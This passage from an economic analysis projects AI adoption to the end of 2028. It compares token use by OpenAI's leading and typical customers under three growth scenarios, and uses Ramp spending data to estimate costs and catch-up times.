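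Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The difference would probably appear in diffusion before output. In the model, the scenarios' economic outcomes diverge almost entirely after 2027, but by the end of that year diffusion is already nearly twice as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. However, no regular survey measures how often people use AI for the tasks it can do.

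The model also can't forecast the gap between firms, because it has only one diffusion rate for the whole economy. A rate of 40% could mean that every firm uses AI for 40% of suitable work, or that 40% of the economy uses it for all suitable work and the rest doesn't use it at all. Korinek and colleagues mention differences between firms as a possible addition to the model.

### Three scenarios to the end of 2028

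The lag formulas can project the gap, starting from June 2026, when OpenAI's leading customers used 8.3 times as much AI as its typical customers. Typical customers' use is growing about 2.4-fold a year. Assuming the ratio was 2.6 in mid-2025, as it was in January 2026, the leaders' use has recently grown about 7.7-fold a year (2.4 × 8.3 / 2.6).

- **Steady followers:** both groups keep their recent growth.
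- **Faster followers:** typical customers speed up to the leaders' recent growth, and the leaders keep it.
- **Slower leaders:** the leaders slow to typical customers' present growth.

| End of 2028 | Followers' use (June 2026 = 1) | Leaders' use | Leaders as a multiple of followers | Time behind | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady followers | 9 | 1,365 | 153 | 30 months | 69 months |
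| Faster followers | 165 | 1,365 | 8.3 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Slower leaders | 9 | 74 | 8.3 | 29 months | 29 months |

The followers' growth determines how many months behind they are. If it holds steady, their use at the end of 2028 will be 8.9 times its June 2026 level, just above the 8.3 times that level that the leaders had reached in June 2026. The followers would then be about two and a half years behind, whether the leaders grow quickly or slowly after June 2026. Even if the leaders' growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the followers would still be 28 months behind, although the multiple between the two groups' use would shrink to 2.6. The slowest and fastest growth that OpenAI reports for typical customers is 1.9-fold and 2.8-fold. At those rates, the followers would be roughly 25 to 32 months behind in the first and third scenarios.

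The multiple depends on both growth rates, and the leaders' rate is harder to guess. Cost makes the first two scenarios doubtful. If Ramp's top tenth of firms used 165 times as many tokens, they would pay about $132,000 per employee a month at today's prices. If prices kept falling by 41% every six months, the bill would still be around $9,400 a month, as much as many employees earn. For the median firm, with the same growth and price cuts, it would be less than $200. Cost is therefore likely to slow the leaders' growth well before it slows the followers'.

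Ramp's latest figures point to an outcome between the second and third scenarios. From July to October, AI spending per employee grew at an annualized rate of 3.5-fold at the median firm and 2.3-fold at the top tenth of firms. If token use by OpenAI's typical and leading customers grew at those rates from June 2026, the leaders would use about three times as many tokens as typical customers at the end of 2028. Typical customers would then be where the leaders had been 15 months earlier, and would need about ten more months to reach the leaders' end-of-2028 level.

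That projection is based on only three months of spending by a different set of firms. It also leaves out companies that don't use AI at all, which will still be about half of American employers if adoption continues at its present rate.
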